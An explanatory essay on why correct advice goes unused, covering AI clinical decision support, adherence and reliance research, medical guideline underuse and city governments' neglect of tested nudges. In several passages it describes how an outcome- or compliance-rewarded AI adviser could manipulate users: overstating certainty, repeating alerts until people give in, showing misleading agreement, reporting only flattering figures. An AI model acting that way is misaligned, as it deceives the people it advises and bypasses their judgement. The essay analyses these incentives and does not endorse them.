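# Correct AI advice that people do not follow, and the pressure on AI advisers to manipulate

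## Why good advice is not enough

People often don't follow good advice. Doctors pass over proven treatments, governments fail to adopt well-tested policies, and people frequently keep their own wrong answer after an AI system gives them the correct one. The loss from ignoring AI advice grows as AI systems become more accurate than the people they advise. In a study in *Science*, an AI diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex medical cases (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

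The adoption gap is the difference between what correct advice would achieve if people followed it and what it achieves in use. The gap is also a temptation for anyone building an AI adviser. If the system's reward depends on results, that reward is higher when people comply, and one way to get compliance is to influence people in ways they don't notice or would object to.

### A clinician and an alert

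Suppose a clinician in a busy clinic sees a four-year-old with a cough and three days of mild fever. She types her notes and enters a prescription for an antibiotic. A panel on her screen turns red and warns that the notes point to a viral infection, so an antibiotic is unlikely to help. It recommends removing the prescription and seeing the child again if the fever lasts.

This is clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or alerts during care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a similar real product, AI Consult, which runs in the background of visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It grades possible errors green, yellow or red, and one of its red alerts helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

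The imagined clinician may leave her prescription as it is because four more patients are waiting, the mother came for medicine, and a red alert last week turned out to be wrong. Or she may have heard crackles in the child's chest and not typed that yet. A warranted rejection is one made for a good reason, such as a fact the adviser lacked or a different aim, so only the crackles would make hers warranted. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a Kenyan trial of AI Consult in which clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the red-alert advice that experts reviewed, although the experts rated 91.8% of it safe and appropriate.

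### What the adviser's reward can measure

Suppose a developer wants to improve the alert system by training it against a score. The simplest score is accuracy. Experts read the notes and decide whether the child needs an antibiotic, and the system earns a point when its advice matches their decision. The clinician's response does not affect the score, so training does not reward the system for pressuring her.

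A compliance score counts how often a prescriber deletes a prescription after an alert, whether or not the alert was correct. The system can raise this score by being right more often, but also by sounding more certain than the evidence justifies, repeating the alert until she gives in, or flagging only the prescriptions she already doubted.

Patients and clinics care about outcomes, such as whether the child recovers and avoids side effects from a drug that didn't help. An outcome-optimised adviser is an AI system that developers train or select on what happens after its advice, rather than only on the advice's accuracy. Unlike a compliance score, rewarding outcomes penalises the system when the person it advises follows bad advice. But a correct alert that the person ignores changes nothing for the child, so the system gets no reward for it. So the system still has an incentive to get people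 to comply, as a means to better outcomes.

Rewarding an adviser for outcomes does not have to lead to manipulation. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) built an adviser that accounts for the probability that the person will follow its advice and can stay silent, so that it gives advice only at critical moments. This is a sensible way to advise a busy clinician, because weighing advice takes effort. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) makes a similar argument for organisations. Reconciling one's own judgement with contradictory advice takes effort, so advice that people are likely to reject brings less benefit for that effort, however accurate it is.

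### The arithmetic of adherence

Adherence is the share of recommendations that the recipient follows, fully or in part. The simplest model treats it as a coin toss. With probability *a* the clinician does what the system recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. Then

final accuracy = *a* × (adviser's accuracy) + (1 − *a*) × (person's accuracy).

Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and the clinician in 70%. If she follows half of the advice, she is right 80% of the time, ten points below what she would achieve by following all of it. This difference is the adoption gap. The developer can improve her result in two ways. Raising the system's accuracy from 90% to 95% would make her right 82.5% of the time, while raising *a*, the share of advice she follows, from 0.5 to 0.8 would make her right 86% of the time with no improvement in the advice.

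Here, each extra point of adviser accuracy adds half a point to the result, while each extra point of adherence adds only a fifth of a point. But adherence has more room to improve. Even a perfect adviser would lift the result only to 85% if she kept following half its advice, whereas raising adherence by the remaining fifty points would lift it to 90%. The value of each point of adherence is the difference between the adviser's accuracy and the person's, so it rises as AI systems become more accurate relative to people. With an adviser at 80% and a person at 40%, ten more points of adherence add four points to the result, twice as much as in the clinic.

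Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, apply the same mixture to chains of decisions, such as a course of treatment. The person follows a blend of the recommended policy and their usual practice, with a weight between 0 and 1 for adherence. In a chain, the result no longer has to fall between those of full compliance and usual practice. They prove that even rare departures from the advice can leave the person arbitrarily worse off than either, because a plan that is good when completed may be dangerous when abandoned halfway.

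A researcher who estimates *a* by counting how often people agree with an AI will overestimate it, because the clinician will often arrive at the system's answer without its help. In a yes-or-no task, if her mistakes are independent of the system's, she agrees with it 66% of the time using only her own judgement. At *a* = 0.5, the observed agreement would be 83%, which would make her seem far more willing to follow the system's advice than she is.

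*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the observed share of recommendations that people accept. It considers decisions with only two options, so a person who overrides wrong advice is always right. In its example, an AI is correct 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its recommendations. If the person can't tell good recommendations from bad, their expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. This rises linearly with the acceptance rate but never exceeds the AI's own 70%. At the same 70% acceptance rate, the person's accuracy would be 100% if they accepted exactly the right recommendations and 40% if they made the worst possible selection.

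### Discerning use

The coin toss leaves out the clinician's ability to judge the advice. Suppose the advice is correct in 90% of cases and she follows it in all of them. In the other 10%, she rejects it and is right 70% of the time. Her accuracy is then 90% plus 7%, or 97%, compared with 90% if she had always followed the advice.

If the clinician's mistakes and the system's are independent, then out of 100 patients both are right about 63, only the system is right about 27, only the clinician is right about 7, and both are wrong about 3. In a yes-or-no task, she will get those last 3 wrong unless she comes to doubt an alert that agrees with her. How many of the other patients she gets right depends on how she handles the 34 disagreements.

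In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions to measure how people respond when an AI disagrees with them. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. People mostly kept their own answer in both cases, so the second figure does not by itself show good judgement.

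Berger and colleagues separate the two abilities using signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. A quantity called *d′* measures how well someone distinguishes correct advice from incorrect, while the response bias measures how ready they are to take advice of any quality. The pooled rates give a *d′* of about 0.43, which is low, and a clear bias against changing one's mind. The table applies these rates, along with some alternatives, to the clinic.

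| The clinician's handling of disagreements | Switches when the system is right | Switches when the system is wrong | Patients right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates found by Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 77.8 |
| Same rates, system improved to 95% accuracy | 34% | 20% | 79.0 |
| Never accepts wrong advice, otherwise the same | 34% | 0% | 79.2 |
| More willing to switch, no better at judging (same *d′*) | 80% | 66% | 87.0 |
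| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 90.0 |
| Switches only when the system is right | 100% | 0% | 97.0 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts for a real clinic, since the AI systems in the pooled data were right only 77% of the time and people may treat a better system differently. The fourth row is still uncomfortable, because a clinician who becomes more pliable without becoming wiser gains more than nine points, while learning to resist every piece of bad advice, with no other change, adds less than one and a half. So discernment doesn't remove the pressure toward compliance. As long as the adviser is much better than the person and the person is reluctant, a score based on outcomes will favour whatever makes the person give way. Only gains beyond 90 require judgement. When the person is more accurate than the adviser, though, a greater readiness to take advice can make the results worse.

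*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a controlled experiment. In it, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, or both. Final accuracy was 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% for those who saw everything, so even the latter group would have done better by accepting every overall verdict.

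The five-point gain came from people following the AI's advice more often. Between those two groups, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the rate at which people caught wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Across all four groups, the changes in catching wrong advice were not statistically significant, but when the researchers looked at the separate verdicts alone, showing them reduced that rate from 41.9% to 35.8%. People took agreement between the two verdicts as a reason to trust the overall one, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Nobody in the experiment set out to mislead anyone, but a system trained on final accuracy would have scored higher for displaying that agreement, and a developer tracking only final accuracy would have considered the display an improvement.

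Researchers distinguish appropriate reliance from compliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference, which excludes people who do well by accepting everything from an accurate system. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell one case from another. The goal for an adviser is that people judge well which advice to follow. A higher adherence rate is an improvement only if the additional advice people follow is mostly right and they can still reject wrong advice.

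### What "correct" advice means

So far "right" has meant agreement with an answer key, which in the car experiment came from three independent automotive experts. In a clinic the word has at least three meanings, and advice can be right in one sense but wrong in another.

Advice can be correct as a prediction, meaning that the child's infection is in fact viral or, if the system gives a probability, that about 85% of the infections it rates 85% likely to be viral are viral. It can also be correct as the action that works best on average for patients like this one. The most likely diagnosis doesn't by itself determine the best action. Suppose that treating a bacterial infection does ten units of good and giving a useless antibiotic does one unit of harm. If the chance that the infection is bacterial is 15%, treating everyone brings an expected 1.5 units of benefit and 0.85 units of harm per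 patient. A clinician would then be right to prescribe, even though she and the system both think the infection is probably viral. If the benefit were small enough or the harm large enough, it would be better not to prescribe.

Finally, advice can be correct for a particular person's aims. "Wait and see" may be the best policy for most children but the wrong one for this child if the family lives a day's travel away and cannot come back should the fever last. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that there may be no answer key for personal and moral advice.

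These distinctions decide what counts as a failure to follow good advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet collect cases from business where people had reasons for overriding an algorithm. Warehouse workers at Alibaba packed some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software did not account for which items fold or compress. Others may have chosen larger boxes to save themselves effort, an aim their employer did not share. In a field experiment at a retailer of car parts, merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and profitability fell by 5.77%. Yet their overrides raised profits on products in their growth stage, where the tool had little sales history to use, and the company would have lost those gains if an adviser had persuaded the merchants to follow the tool every time.

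### Working definitions

People discussing this subject use several words for influence loosely. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, but the following definitions are enough to start with.

- Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through reasons, evidence or appeals that they can recognise and reject.
- A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without removing options or changing costs much.
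- Deception is leading someone to a false belief, whether by false statements or by true ones selected to mislead.
- Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement.
- Implementation science is the study of how proven practices come, or fail to come, into routine use.

Showing a clinician an on-screen panel that lists the signs of a viral infection is persuasion. Giving her a prescription form that starts with no antibiotic selected is a nudge. Falsely telling her that colleagues always follow this alert is deception, and it is also manipulation because it works by deceiving her. Showing her a countdown timer that has no medical purpose, only to hurry her into agreeing, is manipulation too. Before considering any of these, implementation scientists would ask what in her training, her workload or the way the clinic runs kept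 the right treatment from being the usual one.

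## Why proven treatments and guidelines go unused in medicine

Medicine is a good place to study neglected advice because professional bodies write down so much of theirs. A clinical practice guideline lists the recommended care for a given condition. Auditors can use a patient's records to work out which recommendations applied and count how many the clinicians carried out.

*The quality of health care delivered to adults in the United States* (2003) measured how much of the recommended care patients received. Researchers telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas and, with permission, checked two years of their medical records against 439 indicators of good care. Patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care. The share was similar for prevention, sudden illness and chronic disease, but it varied by condition, from 78.7% for cataracts to 10.5% for alcohol dependence.

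Two decades later, Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2024), in *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, found almost the same figure, 53.2%. They started with 5,609 guideline recommendations, dropped those with weak wording such as "may" or "could", drafted indicators from the rest, and had 41 experts judge them. Nurses then checked the records of 294 care-home residents against the 236 final indicators. All 25 homes were in South Australia, and only 13 of the 24 providers approached took part. If better-run homes were more willing to take part, the true figure is lower. On the other hand, care that was given but not recorded would count as a failure, such as when a nurse turned a bedridden resident every four hours but did not write it down.

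The measured share of recommended care that patients receive depends heavily on what auditors count, so it would be too simple to conclude that medicine delivers half of what it should and has not improved in twenty years. *Disparities in receipt of recommended care among younger versus older medicare beneficiaries* used other indicators and found that Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, received 72.1% of recommended care between 2001 and 2008. In *Gaps in Guideline-Concordant Care in Diabetic Kidney Disease* (2026), only 22.7% of patients received every element of care that applied to them, although about half had each of the two main tests. All-or-nothing scoring can give a low figure even when most patients receive each element. If a patient needs four things and each happens 70% of the time, independently of the others, only 24% of patients get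 all four.

Most of these indicators detect underuse, where clinicians fail to provide something that works. *Developing a framework to guide the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes underuse from overuse, where clinicians provide something ineffective or harmful (such as an antibiotic for a child with a viral cough), and from misuse, where they give a proven treatment to the wrong patients.

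### The 17-year figure

Researchers also measure how long research takes to reach practice, and the most common figure is 17 years. Balas and Boren (2000) calculated it in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* by adding up the delays that separate studies had measured at successive stages of the process.

They then made their own estimate from nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) after a heart attack. For each procedure, they divided the current rate of use by the number of years since the landmark trial. On average, use had risen by 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it takes 15.6 years to get from zero to 50%. Earlier studies suggested that findings need at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years to get from there to 50% use.

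The calculation assumes that use starts at zero and rises in a straight line, and it counts a practice as adopted at 50% use. At the same pace, reaching 80% would take 25 years. The average also combines practices that spread at very different speeds. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached 20% use about 18 years after their trial, a pace that would take 45 years to reach 50%. Cholesterol screening reached 65% in about 11 years, so at a steady pace it passed 50% in under nine. Averaging the nine times to reach 50%, instead of the nine speeds, gives roughly 20 years.

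Other estimates of the lag are hard to compare with this one. Some researchers measure from ethical approval, some from first publication and some from a patent, and their end point may be a guideline, a marketing licence or a much-cited paper. Very few follow a treatment into routine use.

The 17-year figure was widely repeated anyway. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential American report on health care, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years". Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, counted 2,237 citations of the original article by April 2025. They read the 135 most recent in English and found that 77 cited it for the 17-year gap and another 28 for the general point that change takes too long. They object that the article never supported a flat 17 years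 and that it describes a time before smartphones, social media and most of implementation science.

Later evidence supports the rough size of the number more than its exact value. *So what?* (2025) reports a newer study of five cancer-control practices, which took an average of 15 years to get from publication to implementation, ranging from 13 years for advice to quit smoking to 21 years for mammography. This doesn't fully answer Thomson and colleagues, because nobody can observe a fifteen-year lag in research less than fifteen years old. Every such estimate therefore describes how quickly medicine adopted research in the past.

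### Where the advice gets lost

Knowing how long adoption took doesn't explain what delayed it. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) collected 120 surveys of doctors and sorted the obstacles into seven kinds. It arranged them by the order in which a guideline affects a doctor: first her knowledge, then her attitudes, then her behavior. An obstacle at any of these stages can keep the clinician with the coughing child from following the guideline.

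The evidence on needless antibiotics is unusually good for each step. *Barriers and enablers to using evidence-based antibiotic prescription guidelines in primary care* (Bursey, Patey and colleagues, 2026) combines 23 interview and focus-group studies covering 516 family doctors in 16 countries. All the studies concerned colds, sore throats, bronchitis and similar infections, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics unless there are clear signs that bacteria are the cause.

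One reason guidelines go unused is that many doctors don't know them. Across surveys that measured awareness, a median of 54.5% of doctors didn't know the guideline existed, with a range of 1% to 84%. Only three surveys also measured whether doctors knew the guideline's contents, and in all three, more doctors were unfamiliar with the contents than were unaware of the guideline. Bursey and colleagues found that some doctors were misinformed about when antibiotics help or how resistance develops. But ignorance can't be the main reason doctors don't follow advice on antibiotics, because the basic recommendation is widely known.

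Doctors object more readily to guidelines in general than to specific ones. Cabana and colleagues found 43 questions about guidelines in general, and at least a tenth of respondents disagreed with the guidelines in 41 of them, often because they seemed like cookbooks or a threat to autonomy. For specific guidelines, it was 29 of 47 questions. Some of the family doctors whom Bursey and colleagues cover put the patient in the room ahead of antibiotic resistance, which mostly harms other people later. These doctors' aim does differ from that of the guidelines, but it gives them no reason to prescribe antibiotics for a virus, because the drugs don't help the patient.

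Doctors may not follow a guideline if they don't believe it will help. Counselling smokers raises the share who quit from about 3% to 5%, so a doctor who counsels a hundred smokers produces two extra successes and can't tell which two they are. The benefit is large across a country, but an individual doctor barely sees it. Doctors also can't easily see the benefit of withholding antibiotics. In 18 of the 23 studies, doctors said they prescribed to avoid missing a complication or something serious. A child who gets worse without the drug comes back to the same clinic, while a resistant infection that one prescription helped to cause will turn up somewhere else, with no link to the doctor who wrote it.

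Doctors also sometimes leave guidelines unused because they doubt their own ability to apply them. A doctor may accept that most coughs are viral but not trust herself to recognize one that isn't.

In all 14 surveys that asked whether habits from earlier practice were a barrier to following guidelines, more than a fifth of doctors said they were, and the median was 42%. Cabana and colleagues add that dropping an established practice may be harder than taking up a new one, which would make overuse harder to reduce.

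Doctors who know the advice and agree with it may still lack the time, tools or authority to act on it. Cabana and colleagues give the example of obstetricians who may be unable to follow a guideline on avoiding planned caesareans if their hospital has no anaesthetist on call around the clock. In the kidney audit, only 49.3% of diabetic patients had taken a urine test that can reveal a warning sign of kidney damage, so the question of treatment never came up for the rest. Among those whose test showed the sign, 78.9% were taking the recommended type of drug. In the antibiotic studies, doctors described prescribing under time pressure, and some said that explaining a refusal takes too long.

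Doctors mentioned patients' expectations in 21 of the studies that Bursey and colleagues reviewed, more studies than for any other factor. In *The Role of Point-of-Care C-Reactive Protein Testing in Antibiotic Prescribing*, a survey of 154 Swiss general practitioners, 79 of the 354 barriers they listed concerned patients who wanted or expected an antibiotic, more than any other cause. Some doctors in the interview studies prescribed to protect their relationship with the patient or to avoid losing business. Others said their patients mostly wanted a diagnosis and reassurance that it was nothing serious, so doctors may be imagining at least part of the demand.

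These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the causes. Of the 120 surveys, 70 asked about a single kind of barrier and none asked about more than five, so the medians come from different doctors answering questions about different guidelines. Bursey and colleagues warn that the number of interview studies that mention a barrier doesn't measure its importance either. All of this evidence also relies on what doctors say about themselves, and they may find it easier to blame an insistent mother than their own routine.

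### What two frameworks predict

COM-B, a newer framework in wide use, explains a behaviour by the person's capability, opportunity and motivation, which act on one another, rather than as steps along a path. *Hungarian general practice paediatricians’ antibiotic prescribing behaviour for suspected respiratory tract infections* applies it to prescribing. Capability covers knowledge and skill, such as awareness of antibiotic resistance. Opportunity covers everything outside the doctor, including which drugs are available and how the public feels about antibiotics. Motivation covers how the doctor weighs workload, the patient's demands and her own attitudes.

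The two frameworks differ most in how they classify a mother who insists on antibiotics. Cabana and colleagues class her as an external barrier, something that stops a doctor who is willing to follow the guideline. COM-B separates the public's attitude to antibiotics from the weight the doctor gives to that attitude. If the public's attitude is the problem, a campaign aimed at parents should reduce prescribing, but if doctors overestimate how much parents want antibiotics, showing them what parents actually say would be enough.

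The table sets out what one would expect to see in the clinic if a given cause were the main one.

| Main cause of the needless antibiotic | Cabana and colleagues | COM-B | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know that the drug is useless here | Knowledge | Capability | Teaching works, but only on doctors who didn't already know |
| She fears missing a serious infection | Attitudes | Motivation | She prescribes less when she can test or re-examine the child |
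| She prescribes from habit | Attitudes | Motivation | She passes a quiz on the guideline and prescribes anyway |
| The waiting room is full | External barrier | Opportunity | The same doctor prescribes more on busy days |
| The mother expects a prescription | External barrier | Opportunity and motivation | She prescribes more to parents who ask, or whom she believes want it |

These predictions matter because a remedy for one cause does little about another. Cabana and colleagues give the example of reminders, which can work in a clinic where forgetting is the only obstacle but can fall short if the doctors also doubt the advice.

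### Alert fatigue

Software reminders can cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because they see many and few of them matter. Conventional clinical decision support follows fixed rules, so it may warn a doctor every time they prescribe a listed pair of risky drugs, even if the patient has taken both safely for years.

Suppose a system interrupts a doctor with 100 warnings a week, and 10 of them point to something she should change. Because nine out of ten warnings require no action, she soon starts clicking through without reading and overrides all 100. A reviewer would judge 90% of those overrides appropriate, even though she missed every warning that mattered. A colleague who reads the warnings and acts on eight of the ten important ones overrides the other 92, and about 98% of those overrides are appropriate. The two doctors differ little in either their override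 rate or the share of overrides judged appropriate. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to count how many of the ten important warnings each doctor acted on.

Adding warnings can make this worse. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts a week, ten of them useful. Worried about being blamed for an omission, the vendor adds 50 more, of which one is useful. The share worth reading falls from 10% to about 7%, and the doctor has less reason to read the original ten. The vendor avoids one visible failure, but everyone who uses the system is slightly worse off.

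Most of the advice that clinicians did not fully follow in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult was sound, so false alarms cannot explain every ignored alert. Some prompts also change practice. Balas and Boren cite a pooled analysis of 33 studies in which prompting doctors raised the delivery of preventive care, such as flu vaccination, by 13.1%.

### When declining the advice is right

An audit counts every omitted treatment against the clinician, even when the clinician had a good reason to omit it. One common good reason is that the patient differs from the people in the trial. According to Balas and Boren, only 4% to 13% of patients who had coronary bypass surgery would have qualified for the trials that established its benefit. The operation may well have helped the rest, but the trials had not tested it on people like them.

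Guidelines can also be hard to apply to patients with several illnesses. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* (2025) examined 2,509 recommendations on diseases that often occur together and found that 72% addressed a single disease. A doctor who follows every such recommendation for a patient with four conditions may prescribe drugs that work against each other.

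Advice can also go out of date. The landmark trial of beta-blockers after a heart attack appeared in 1982, and Balas and Boren listed the drugs among the procedures that were spreading slowly, with 61.9% use. The American Academy of Family Physicians reported in its summary of the 2003 American audit that only 45% of heart-attack patients received them, and counted this among the serious gaps in care.

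The old trials of beta-blockers came before doctors routinely reopened the blocked artery after a heart attack and prescribed statins and stronger anti-clotting drugs, as Borja Ibáñez explains in the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research at ESC Congress* (2025). Ibáñez presented REBOOT, a trial that assigned about 8,000 patients in Spain and Italy to take a beta-blocker or go without, and found no benefit overall. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pooled five trials with 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally and who had no other reason to take the drug. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of those on beta-blockers died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those without.

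By then, more than 80% of patients with uncomplicated heart attacks were going home on beta-blockers, according to CNIC, the Spanish research centre that led REBOOT. About 70% of survivors now have normal heart function. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that guidelines should stop recommending routine use for these patients, while those with weakened hearts should stay on the drug. The question was still open in August, when the European Society of Cardiology held a formal congress debate, *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (2026). Beta-blockers after a heart attack were once a textbook case of underuse, but for most patients they are now probably overused.

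A doctor who forgot the beta-blocker in 1997 still made a mistake, because the evidence of the time favoured it and she had no reason for leaving it out. But medicine needs some people who doubt standard advice. REBOOT was possible only because doctors were willing to let half of the patients in the trial go without a drug that guidelines recommended.

Doctors can also drop a treatment quickly. *Real World Impact of Comparative Effectiveness Research Findings on Clinical Practice* (2014) reports that American hormone-therapy prescriptions fell almost immediately from 90 million to 57 million after a large trial of oestrogen plus progestin for women past menopause. The article describes this as an exception, helped by heavy publicity that very few studies get.

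Thomson and colleagues conclude more generally that nobody has worked out how fast adoption ought to be. Fast adoption makes sense when a practice is low-risk, the evidence is strong and the organisation is ready. In other cases, a deliberate delay can allow time to adapt the practice or learn that it doesn't work. They cite the rush to treat COVID-19 with unproven drugs such as ivermectin as a warning. But anyone who dislikes a recommendation can use this argument to call for more time, so a delay is easier to defend when someone can name the finding that would end it.

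### What persuasion could change

An adviser that offers reasons and evidence can only address causes that lie in what people know or believe. Several causes in the antibiotic case are of this kind. The clinician may overestimate how often a mild cough turns dangerous or how much the mother wants antibiotics, or underestimate how much one prescription adds to resistance. Good evidence could correct each of these mistakes. A doctor who doubts smoking advice because she never sees it work could also learn from figures for the whole population.

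Changing a clinician's mind may not change what she does. *Transforming Mental Health Delivery Through Behavioral Economics and Implementation Science* (2019) describes several randomised trials in which training improved clinicians' knowledge of proven therapies and their attitudes towards them, but did not change their practice. Habit is one likely reason, since a doctor who agrees with a guideline can still write her usual prescription at the end of a long day.

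Persuading a clinician will not provide a missing anaesthetist, a urine test that nobody ordered or ten more minutes per patient. Someone might instead persuade the manager who sets the budget. If an adviser pushes the clinician harder anyway, she can comply only by taking time from something else, perhaps from another patient who needs it more.

Pressure can change behaviour even when reasons do not. Cabana and colleagues accepted this in 1999, when they wrote that change through knowledge and attitudes is "probably more sustainable than indirect manipulation of behavior alone". They did not test that claim, and an adviser rewarded for today's prescription has little reason to care whether the change lasts. In the clinic, though, the patient's mother may be the one who needs convincing. She came for medicine, and a clinician with four patients waiting does not have time to explain why her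 child doesn't need it.

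## Why governments leave good evidence unused

A doctor may never have seen a guideline, or may doubt that it fits her patients. City officials who run their own experiment have neither problem, because they choose the question and test the answer on their own residents. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2024) studied what officials did with the results of such experiments.

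Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that applies behavioural science to public services. In one trial, a city sent some people with overdue traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid within three months. Other trials used postcards, emails or texts, for example to get police applicants to turn up for an exam.

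These changes should have been easy to adopt because they were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and most legal and political objections had come up before the trial began. Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking the departments what they had sent since the trials, and got an answer for all 73. They counted a trial as adopted if the city had used at least one of the new versions afterwards, even if it later stopped. By this generous standard, cities adopted 20 of the 73, or 27%. At least one new version had improved the outcome in 78% of the trials, and by a statistically significant amount in 45%.

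### Routine mattered more than results

The researchers also asked 118 people, most of them academics, nudge-unit staff or government workers, to predict the findings. On average, they expected cities to adopt 32% of the trials, which was close to the actual rate, but they were much worse at predicting which trials cities would adopt. The table compares their forecasts, some of which come from the policy brief by DellaVigna and colleagues, with what cities did.

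| Type of trial | Forecast adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a harmful one | 11% | 25% |
| Helpful, but not statistically significant | 23% | 25% |
| Helpful and statistically significant | 47% | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 13% | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 49% | 38% |
| Tested a new communication | 30% | 12% |
| Changed an existing communication | 41% | 67% |

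Cities were almost as likely to adopt a change that had failed as one that had clearly worked. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, but the difference could be due to chance. The differences between cities could also be due to chance. Larger cities adopted 32% of the changes they tested, and smaller ones 22%. Cities with a certificate for being "data-driven" adopted 30%, compared with 24% for the rest. The rate was 33% when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% when no one was. However, 73 trials are too few to rule out that some of these factors matter a fair amount.

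The last two rows differ from the others. Cities adopted what was tested in 14 of the 21 trials that changed a communication they already sent, but in only 6 of the 52 that tested a new one. Forecasters expected a gap of 11 percentage points between these adoption rates, but the actual gap was 55. Government workers came closest, with a forecast of 22 points.

The results did influence officials when the city already had a letter to change. In those trials, cities adopted 90% of the changes that had a significant benefit and 45% of the others. For new communications, the published counts imply that cities kept one of the 23 that had a significant benefit. They dropped two that had changed the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

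### Organisational inertia

DellaVigna and colleagues' main explanation is organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its routines already provide for. They divide adoption into two decisions, first whether the city sends anything and then what it writes. If the city already mails a notice about business taxes every year, the first decision is made. Someone has the job of sending the notice, and changing the wording takes little extra work. A new reminder goes out during the trial because people make a special effort, but afterwards nobody has the job of sending it.

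If this is right, we would expect cities that did not adopt a new communication to have sent nothing, rather than gone back to a different wording. All of them sent nothing.

The researchers found almost the same gap for emails and texts, which cost next to nothing to send, so the budget that existing letters already have for paper and postage probably doesn't explain it. The gap was also just as large between trials in the same city, which makes it less likely that it arises because departments that already write to residents are better run. But nobody assigned trials at random to new or existing communications, so a hidden difference between departments could still account for part of the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues also cite some support from a study of aid projects, in which innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, although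 these may also have been cheaper.

"Inertia" covers several possible causes, so the researchers asked officials what would help them adopt a successful nudge. They received answers about 25 trials in which cities had not used a promising result, and 45 officials in other cities also responded. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made the nudge a priority. Staff time, training, funding and technical help ranked in the middle, and stronger evidence and reminders ranked last. One official explained that evaluation was an extra on top of people's normal jobs, so if their manager doesn't expect it, "it falls off their priority list". State governments have similar trouble. For *Evidence-based Practices and US State Government Civil Servants*, Cheng, Thompson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 323 civil servants in three states and interviewed 36. The main obstacles they found include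 lack of time and resources, and decisions split among too many people.

If cities had adopted every change that helped, the trials would have improved their target outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The changes they did adopt yielded 0.89 points, leaving an adoption gap of 1.81 points. Nearly all of the gap came from new communications, where cities gained 0.32 of a possible 2.48 points, compared with 2.31 of a possible 3.24 for existing communications.

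These figures depend on the effects lasting, and they exclude the staff time needed to keep a new mailing going. Some cities may have had better uses for that time. The strict definition of adoption also excludes some benefits, since in 22% of trials officials said they had used similar ideas elsewhere or later run trials of their own.

### What officials look for in a study

Most officials don't get to run their own trials, so they have to judge other people's research. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) tested how 1,713 US local officials do this. Each official saw four pairs of imaginary programmes, meant to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and said which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of each programme to measure how much each one changed the officials' choices.

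Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable politics, such as support from the city council, added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics. Low cost added 5.7 points, and the ability to use existing processes added 5.4. The quality of the evidence made little difference. Focus groups are a poor way to measure a programme's effects, yet a randomised experiment added only 2.2 points over a focus group, which was not statistically significant. Officials also tended to assume that a study reporting a large effect was a better study.

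The wording of a result mattered too. In the eviction scenario, a fall from 6% to 4.5% can be described as a drop of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25%. Officials were over ten percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they saw the percentage change than when they saw either of the other versions. An adviser rewarded for getting programmes adopted would have a reason to report only the 25%.

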